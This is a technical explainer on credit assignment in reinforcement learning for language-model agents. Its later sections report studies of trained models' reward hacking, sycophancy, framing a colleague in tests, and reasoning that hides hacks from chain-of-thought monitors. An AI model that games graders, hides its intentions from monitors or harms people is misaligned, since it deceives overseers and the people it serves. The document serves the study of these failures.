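Tool calls divide a trajectory at natural points. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, use these points in a method called CARL. The agent writes a tool call, reads the raw output and writes a short extract, which replaces the output in its context. Later it gives an answer. A critic predicts the chance of success at each boundary, and each segment's advantage is the change across it:

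$$A_{\text{call}} = V_{\text{output}} - V_{\text{before}}, \qquad A_{\text{extract}} = V_{\text{extract}} - V_{\text{output}}, \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = R - V_{\text{extract}}.$$

Suppose a search raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, but the extract omits the key fact and lowers the chance to 0.2. The agent then guesses correctly. The advantages of these three steps are +0.4, −0.7 and +0.8, so training discourages the bad extract even though the trajectory succeeded.

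This requires a $\lambda$ below 1. At $\lambda = 1$, each segment's advantage is the final reward minus the value before the segment. If rewards are either 0 or 1, no segment of a successful trajectory can then receive a negative advantage, and no segment of a failed one can receive a positive one. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, the average score over five benchmarks was 48.0 at $\lambda = 0$, 48.1 at 0.1 and 40.9 at 1.

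Kumar and colleagues compared CARL with Search-R1, a framework for training search agents. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three question-answering benchmarks.

| Method | Unit of credit | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with GRPO | Whole trajectory | 25.8 | 31.5 |
| Search-R1 with PPO | Token | 24.8 | 35.5 |
| CARL | Segment | 35.4 | 42.2 |

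Unlike the other methods, CARL also replaces raw tool output with extracts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment. The test of $\lambda$ is better evidence because it changed only how CARL computed advantages.

The critic's task is easier here than in ordinary PPO because it estimates values at only a few boundaries, and the context changes a lot at each one. Its prediction rose after 79.4% of successful extracts and fell after 72.1% of extracts that lost an answer the search had found. Training the critic before the policy increased the 7-billion-parameter model's lead over PPO on one benchmark from 1.7 points to 5.1.

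CARL also led to fewer unnecessary searches than PPO. On questions that the 7-billion-parameter model could sometimes answer from memory, the model trained with CARL used a tool 38.6% of the time and was right 87.0% of the time. The model trained with PPO used a tool 82.6% of the time and was right 77.2% of the time. Kumar and colleagues attribute the unnecessary searches to trajectory-level credit, which reinforces them whenever the final answer is correct. But trajectory-level credit reinforces correct answers reached without a search just as much, so on average it doesn't favor searching. A more likely cause is noise, or a habit of searching that the model learned on harder questions.

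### Updating the last turn first

Hu and colleagues keep a single advantage for each trajectory but change the order of the updates. They are concerned that a group baseline no longer guarantees improvement when PPO applies its clip to token-level updates. The errors from assigning credit uniformly cancel in a plain policy gradient, but clipping can remove some of the terms needed for them to cancel.

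Their method, SeeUPO, treats each turn as if a separate agent took it. After sampling a batch, the program updates the policy on the last turns, then on the second-to-last turns, and so on back to the first. Before moving back one turn, it multiplies the trajectory's advantage by the importance ratio of the response it has just trained on:

$$M_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{response}_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{response}_t)}\,M_{t+1},$$

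starting from the reward minus the group mean.

In the three-turn example, suppose the agent has found the right page and the first update raises its chance of answering correctly from 0.90 to 0.95. A successful trajectory then passes 0.5 × 0.95/0.90 = 0.53 back to the query, and one that ended in a wrong answer passes back −0.5 × 0.05/0.10 = −0.25 instead of −0.5. The query is penalized less for a later mistake that the model is now less likely to make. The effect may be weaker in practice, because Hu and colleagues compute ratios much as GSPO does, and GSPO's length normalization keeps them close to 1.

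They trained Qwen3-14B on two benchmarks of tool use. The table gives average success in percent.

| Method | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 35.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| GSPO | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| SeeUPO, last turn first | 63.6 | 58.0 |
| SeeUPO, first turn first | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| SeeUPO, random order | 33.3 | 51.3 |
| SeeUPO without batch normalization | 39.9 | 54.3 |

Updating the turns in reverse order helps, but SeeUPO beats the other methods even when it starts with the first turn, so most of its lead must come from something else, such as updating the turns separately. Normalization matters even more on AppWorld. Without it, SeeUPO does no better than GRPO there. Each SeeUPO training step took about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO step.

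Hu and colleagues prove that updating the turns in reverse order, from last to first, leads to the best possible policy, but the proof treats each turn's policy as separate. In a language model, all turns share the same parameters, so updating the first turn can undo some of what the model has just learned about the last.

### Testing suspected turning points

Fresh continuations can measure the value of any state without a critic, but running them from every turn of a long trajectory is expensive. PROVER, the method of Jung and colleagues, tests only one segment in each group:

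- *Propose.* A second language model, the judge, reads a successful trajectory and searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties. It then selects up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
- *Verify.* The program restores the environment to its state before those turns and runs eight continuations. It does the same from the state after them. The difference in success rate estimates the segment's advantage.
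- *Credit.* If the difference is positive, the program adds it to GRPO's advantage for the tokens in the segment.

Suppose three of eight trajectories succeed, so each successful one has an advantage of 0.625. In one of these, the judge selects the search query. If three of eight continuations succeed from before the query and seven of eight succeed from after its result, the success rate rises by 0.5. The query's tokens then receive an advantage of 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125, while the other turns keep 0.625.

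Jung and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on household tasks in a text simulator, online shopping, and question answering with search. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra trajectories as PROVER | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| SPO-tree | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| SPO-chain | 50.5 | 60.6 |
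| CriticSearch (a language model labels each action good or bad) | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The second row directly tests whether uniform credit could use the extra sampling equally well, and in this case it could not. The choice of segment also matters. When the program tested random segments instead of the judge's, the larger model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO. In the question-answering task, only 19.5% of random segments had a positive difference, compared with 62.5% of the judge's. Training with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge led to higher scores on all three tasks than training with GPT-5.4, the stronger judge.

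With the larger model, PROVER generated 2% to 17% more tokens per step than GRPO, depending on the task. That count excludes the judge, which cost 4 to 11 cents per step.

Keeping only positive differences introduces a bias. If a useless segment leaves the chance of success at 50%, comparing eight continuations with eight others would still give it a bonus 40% of the time, and the average bonus would be about 0.10. PROVER also leaves failed trajectories unchanged, so it still penalizes their good steps.

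### One advantage per response or one per token

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to keep notes in files while shopping, repairing software, researching questions and developing machine-learning models. The agent's context is limited, so it must reread its notes after the program clears earlier text.

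Their version of PPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. The control computes a separate advantage for each token and is otherwise trained the same way. The table shows success rates, in percent, on 128 tasks of each type.

| Task | One advantage per response | One advantage per token |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 97.1 | 94.0 |
| Software repair | 26.6 | 18.8 |
| Research questions | 55.5 | 47.8 |
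| Machine-learning development | 38.3 | 39.9 |
| Average | 54.4 | 50.1 |

The exception, machine-learning development, amounts to two extra tasks out of 128.

Luo and colleagues set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, so the response-level and token-level advantages differ only in their baseline. Both subtract the critic's prediction from the reward still to come, using the prediction before the response in one case and before each token in the other. Both give the correct gradient on average when the data are on-policy. An accurate critic should make the token-level version less noisy, so that version's lower score suggests that the critic's predictions within responses were poor.

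Chance could also account for much of the difference. When Luo and colleagues trained the response-level version five times, its average score was 55.3 with a standard deviation of 2.9. If the token version varies as much, the difference between single runs of the two versions would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, almost as large as the observed gap of 4.3.

In the VAGEN experiments, by contrast, PPO did much better on two of the five tasks with one advantage per token than with one per turn. It scored 0.91 instead of 0.25 on the robot arm, and 0.61 instead of 0.38 on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On the other three tasks, the two versions were within 0.02 of each other. Neither unit is better in general, and the result probably depends on how well the critic can judge a partial response in each task.

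Another test by Luo and colleagues shows that rewards do reinforce actions taken much earlier. When they left every response that used a memory file out of the policy's loss, average success fell to 21.1%, close to the untrained model's 17.4%. The notes in these files are not rewarded themselves, so the model learns to write them only because the task succeeds later.

### One attempt per task

Group baselines and fresh continuations both require the program to restart from the same state. Schwab points out that this may be impossible for a deployed agent, because a web page may have changed or a transaction may have gone through.

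Restoring an agent's conversation does not restore its external environment. Zhang distinguishes between feeding the same text back to the model, resuming the exact state of text generation, and restoring the environment. Without the environment, it may be impossible to tell from records even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. In Zhang's proof, a hidden fact always matches the recorded action, and the reward is always 1. The same records could come from an environment where the action helps on average or from one where it hurts. REINFORCE avoids this problem while the policy is still acting, because the program samples each action from the visible text alone.

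Waiting time is another reason to use a single attempt per task. Agents finish at very different times, and a group is complete only when its slowest attempt finishes. Luo and colleagues use one attempt per task and run sampling and training at the same time, so no worker has to wait.

Without a group, the baseline must come from other tasks or from a critic:

- *FlashREINFORCE* subtracts the average reward of a batch in which each task appears once. It also averages the loss over each trajectory's tokens.
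- *SAO* (single-rollout asynchronous optimization) and *BPCO* train a critic. Luo and colleagues describe SAO as estimating an advantage for each token and clipping the importance ratio on both sides, which limits the effect of updates made since sampling.

Centering advantages on a batch average ignores differences in difficulty between tasks. For Luo and colleagues' agent, it would give positive advantages to nearly all shopping attempts and negative ones to most software repairs, so they center advantages separately for each type of task, in addition to using a critic.

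FlashREINFORCE's combination of a batch average and division by length is the update that Schwab showed can lower the success rate. He also derived a way to detect this from single attempts. Let $S_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of trajectory $i$, and $T_i$ its length. The test averages the following quantity over all sets of three different trajectories:

$$R_i\,(R_j - R_k)\,\frac{1}{T_j}\,\langle S_i, S_j\rangle.$$

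Trajectory $i$ estimates the direction that raises the reward, $j$ supplies the update and $k$ supplies the baseline. A positive average indicates that the expected update improves the policy. The three trajectories must be different because reusing one in several roles can make a harmful update look helpful on average, as happens in Schwab's example for any batch of 2 to 49 trajectories.

The baseline can also account for trajectory length. According to Schwab, Cognition's coding agent SWE-2 uses a length-weighted average reward as its baseline to reduce variance. Longer trajectories tend to have larger gradients when the loss is summed over tokens, so this weighting should bring the baseline closer to the one that minimizes variance.

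Schwab shows that if the baseline weights trajectories by the inverse of their length and the update also divides by length, the update maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R/T]\,/\,\mathbb{E}[1/T]$, a success rate that gives short trajectories more weight.

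## What else is reinforced along with a rewarded answer?

Training reinforces whatever the rewarded responses have in common, such as their length, their tone or a flawed method that happened to work. A trait tends to become more common if responses that have it earn more reward on average than other responses to the same prompt. Most of these side effects come from the reward and would also occur with exact token-level advantages. Giving every token in a response the same credit adds noise, which can reinforce irrelevant traits by chance.

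### The covariance rule

Suppose a group has eight responses, some of which open with a compliment to the user. Four of the eight earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 for each rewarded response and −0.5 for each of the others.

| | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a compliment | 3 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Without one | 1 | 3 | −0.25 |

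Training on this group favours compliments, whether or not they contributed to the reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule for a policy that can give each response any probability. If the policy maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point, the best solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the reward, and $\eta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Let $g$ be 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's frequency then changes by

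$$\frac{\text{Cov}(g,\,e^{\eta r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}]} \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(g, r), \qquad \text{Cov}(g, r) = q(1-q)\left(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\right),$$

where $q$ is the trait's original frequency and $\bar r$ is an average reward. The approximation holds for small $\eta$. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward leaves the covariance unchanged, so advantages can replace rewards.

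In the example, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.125. With $\eta = 0.1$, compliments rise from 50% of responses to about 51.2%. With a very large $\eta$, they approach 75%, their share among the rewarded responses. Because of the factor $q(1-q)$, a trait's frequency hardly changes if almost every response has it or almost none does.

When rewards are 0 or 1, $\eta$ doesn't affect whether a trait becomes more or less common, but with graded rewards it can. Suppose responses with a trait score 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while all other responses score 1. The trait has the lower average reward, and at $\eta = 0.2$ it becomes rarer. At $\eta = 1$, the few scores of 5 outweigh the many zeros, and a trait that started at 50% rises to 85%.

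A language model can't adjust each response separately, because all of its responses depend on the same parameters. If $G$ is the trait's average frequency and $J$ the average reward, a small step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes $G$ by about

$$\alpha\,\langle\nabla_\theta G,\ \nabla_\theta J\rangle.$$

The two gradients can overlap even if the trait has no covariance with the reward on any prompt. Training on one prompt can therefore spread a trait to others. For example, responses grew longer on questions the model already answered correctly every time. The covariance rule is a good first guess about what training will reinforce, but it can't predict this spread between prompts.

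### Chance reinforcement under uniform credit

On average, uniform credit and exact token-level advantages reinforce the same traits, but they differ in individual groups.

Suppose four of eight responses contain a compliment, and compliments have no effect on the reward. If four of the eight earn a reward, the chance that at least three of the rewarded responses contain a compliment is 17/70, or 24%. Uniform credit would then reinforce compliments by chance, though it would penalize them equally often.

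More samples remove this noise but don't correct a faulty reward. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with compliments, then compliments really do covary with the reward, and even a perfect critic would credit the compliment's tokens for the higher score.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Training with a verifier that checks only the final answer can still reinforce sound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for GRPO with large groups, assuming that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

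Suppose 30% of responses to a problem use sound reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 20% of the rest. The success rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.41 = +0.49 for responses with sound reasoning and 0.2 − 0.41 = −0.21 for those with flawed reasoning.

But a flawed response that reaches the right answer gets +0.59, the same as a sound one. If the policy could adjust each response freely, training would raise the probability of both kinds by the same factor until every answer was correct. Sound reasoning would then account for 0.27/0.41 = 66% of responses, and the other 34% would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. All the advantages would be zero, so training on that problem would make no further progress. The proof therefore shows that sound reasoning becomes more common,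 but not that it replaces flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

Wen and colleagues tested this by repeating DAPO's training of Qwen2.5-32B. A separate 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. After 180 steps, the trained model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On harder questions, the share of answers that were correct rose faster than the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning.

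The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily, which the covariance rule for a single prompt does not predict. Parameters shared across prompts are a likely cause, since a sound method works on many more problems than a lucky shortcut. The judge could also have rated trained models' reasoning as sound more often because their solutions are more complete.

The improvement carried over to some new problems. Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if at least one of $k$ responses had both sound reasoning and the right answer. By this measure, the published DAPO model solved more problems than its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every $k$ up to 1,024. The base model caught up when only the answer had to be right. The benefit was less clear on two easier tests and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

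The proof's assumption can also fail. If a bias from pretraining produces right answers more often than careful reasoning does, training reinforces the bias. Wen and colleagues suggest adding human feedback or examples from a stronger policy in such cases, but did not test either. Exact token-level credit would not fix this, because a flawed step that raises the chance of a right answer has a positive advantage.

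They use the same argument to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew during training, saying that longer reasoning is more often correct. This isn't true of every model. In the data behind *Unlocking the Critic*, when a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem were compared, the correct one was shorter 58% of the time. Rewarding correctness would therefore have slightly favoured shorter responses.

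### Does supervising the output change the reasoning?

Developers read a model's reasoning partly to detect misbehaviour, and many avoid penalizing the reasoning itself so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions. But penalizing the final output also affects the reasoning. Uniform credit gives the reasoning tokens the same negative advantage as the output tokens, and even exact token-level advantages would penalize reasoning that made the bad output more likely.

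Suppose four of eight responses mention cheating in their reasoning, and three of those four cheat, as does one of the other four. If responses that cheat score 0 and the rest score 1, those that mention cheating have an average advantage of −0.25. By the covariance rule, mentions become rarer only because cheating does, and three quarters of the remaining cheats would still be mentioned in the reasoning. The reasoning becomes less reliable for detecting cheating only if training suppresses mentions more broadly, which shared parameters make possible.

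Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite several teams, including Drori and colleagues (2025), who found that pressure from a monitor can make reasoning less informative. Yan and Hewitt trained three models on three tasks without a monitor, once with the correct reward and once with a faulty reward on the output. A separate language model then read the reasoning and judged whether the trained model was pursuing the stated task. The judge's score is 1 if it detects every hack caused by the faulty reward without false alarms, and 0 if it detects none.

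| Task | What the faulty reward favours | Hacks with correct reward | Hacks with faulty reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Judging two equally good responses | Preferring Gemini's to Claude's | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Programming | Passing some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the writing task, some outputs were three times the word limit, although the reasoning was mostly about staying within it.

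The covariance rule suggests why this reasoning persisted. If every response in a group includes a plan to respect the limit and half of them exceed it, the plan has an average advantage of zero. Training then changes the output without directly reinforcing or discouraging the plan. Yan and Hewitt subtracted the group mean, did not divide by the standard deviation or by length, and trained fully on-policy, so distortions from those divisions or from off-policy training can't explain the result.

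The proposed remedy is to describe the reward in the prompt. A language model compares responses that earned different rewards and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours. The method keeps the description that most helps an untrained model score well, and adds it to the prompts during training. The monitor's score rose by an average of 0.24 or 0.42, depending on the metric, and the trained model began to mention the faulty goal in its reasoning. This makes hacks easier to detect but doesn't remove the incentive for them.

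Ordinary rewards can make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two models with GRPO, rewarding only accuracy and format. They then put hints in test questions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer. The table gives the average gain in the monitor's score, which again runs from 0 to 1.

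| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The early gains are probably somewhat too high, because each is the highest from several checkpoints. The effect also varied by model, and training Qwen3-4B on science made its reasoning less informative on programming questions. Xiong and colleagues linked the gains to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, and found little sign that answers came to depend more on the reasoning. Training on instructions after the other subjects raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for a distilled DeepSeek model, though with more training steps in total.

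### Exploiting the grader

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. Suppose a policy uses a trick that always passes the tests in 1% of its attempts at a programming problem, and the other 99% are honest attempts that succeed 10% of the time. The expected reward is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, so the trick has an advantage of 0.891 and honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.009. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, the trick's advantage would be only 0.099. The policy therefore learns to hack much faster on hard problems than on easy ones.

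A group of eight responses has only a 7.7% chance of containing the trick, so the policy may take a while to find it. After that, assigning credit more finely would speed up the hacking by concentrating it on the tokens that commit the response to the trick.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to hack its production coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They used DAPO to train the models on programming problems whose grading had three known flaws.

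In one version, the prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most settings. In another version, the models learned about the flaws beforehand from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and the prompt didn't mention them. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. The four Olmo runs that used the documents misbehaved in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. Most of this came from a test in which the model could frame a colleague, which it did 15% to 65% of the time. The increase over training on the same problems without the flaws was statistically significant for the 32-billion-parameter model but less clear for the 7-billion-parameter one. The documents had already raised the average for two of the four models before any reinforcement learning.

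These tests gave no reward, so the covariance rule for a single prompt does not predict how models behave on them. Any wider effect of the hacking has to come through shared parameters, which may be why the effect varies so much between models.

Golechha and colleagues also found tentative evidence that a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model made the reasoning less honest about hacks. An Olmo model would work on the problem properly in its reasoning and then submit a hack. The penalty may have kept the long reasoning close to its original form while the reward changed the shorter output.

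Anthropic fixes or removes the training environments that reward misbehaviour and adds alignment training. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, the company reports that its audits before release had not revealed how severe the misalignment was, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

### A critic as the reward

The September 2026 experiment in *Unlocking the Critic* tested a reward that was accurate but slightly biased. The researchers trained a critic on about 560,000 verified responses to mathematics problems, froze it, and used its prediction at the end of each response as the reward. The critic ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 96% of the time, but it had the bias against long responses mentioned earlier. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between length and score was −0.43.

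An early version rewarded the raw score, and the policy learned to shorten its responses instead of becoming more accurate. Within 100 steps, responses became 73% shorter and accuracy on new problems fell by 17 points, while the average score rose to 0.70 above the true success rate.

Later runs subtracted a correction for length, estimated separately for correct and incorrect responses so that it wouldn't remove real differences in correctness. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%. The strength is the size of the correction relative to the gap in score between correct and incorrect responses.

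| Reward | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no correction | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Score, correction of 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Score, correction of 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Score, correction of 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Same, with group-relative advantages | +33% | 28.3% | 15.8% |
| Verifier | about 0% | 25.0% | 21.7% |

The strongest correction briefly produced better results than the verifier, but restatements of the answer then rose from about 2 per response to 68.

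The last two rows with a 56% correction separate the effect of the reward from that of uniform credit. One run used PPO and subtracted the critic's prediction at every token, while the other gave each response a single group-relative advantage. Both ended near 16%, so uniform credit did not cause the failure. The failure may have come sooner with group-relative advantages because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences due to length, as it does with length penalties.

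The remedy that worked gave a reward of 1 when the corrected score was above a fixed threshold and 0 when it was below. Changing the length of a response already above the threshold therefore couldn't increase its reward. Over three runs, length stayed within 13% of its starting value. One of the resulting models averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 40.0% before training and 41.8% after training with a verifier instead.

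The length correction was still necessary. With a threshold alone, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. Even with the full remedy, the gap between the share of responses that earned a reward and the true success rate grew from less than 1 point at the start to about 5 points by step 300. Using the verifier for a random half of the responses reduced this gap to 1.3 points.

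### When correcting one trait reinforces another

A penalty can cancel a known bias. Shapira and colleagues study *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Their experiments found that learned rewards often favour such agreement, and that the reward gap predicts whether it becomes more common. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents an increase. Applied to the compliments in the group of eight, the formula is

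$$c = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}\mid\text{with}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}\mid\text{without}]}.$$

At $\eta = 1$, subtracting 0.47 from the reward of each response with a compliment keeps their frequency at 50%.

But the penalty also affects every trait that goes with the penalized one. If the reward loses $\lambda$ for each unit of length $\ell$, another trait $h$ has the covariance

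$$\text{Cov}(h,\,r - \lambda\ell) = \text{Cov}(h, r) - \lambda\,\text{Cov}(h, \ell).$$

If confident responses tend to be shorter than cautious ones, the last term favours confidence even though nobody intended to reward it.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and a learned reward model, with and without a length penalty. Without the penalty, the model's confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. With it, responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed the problem.

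Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts it to another trait. To tell them apart, an evaluation has to include responses from the policy trained on the corrected reward and track other traits, such as confidence and sycophancy, alongside correctness. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved.
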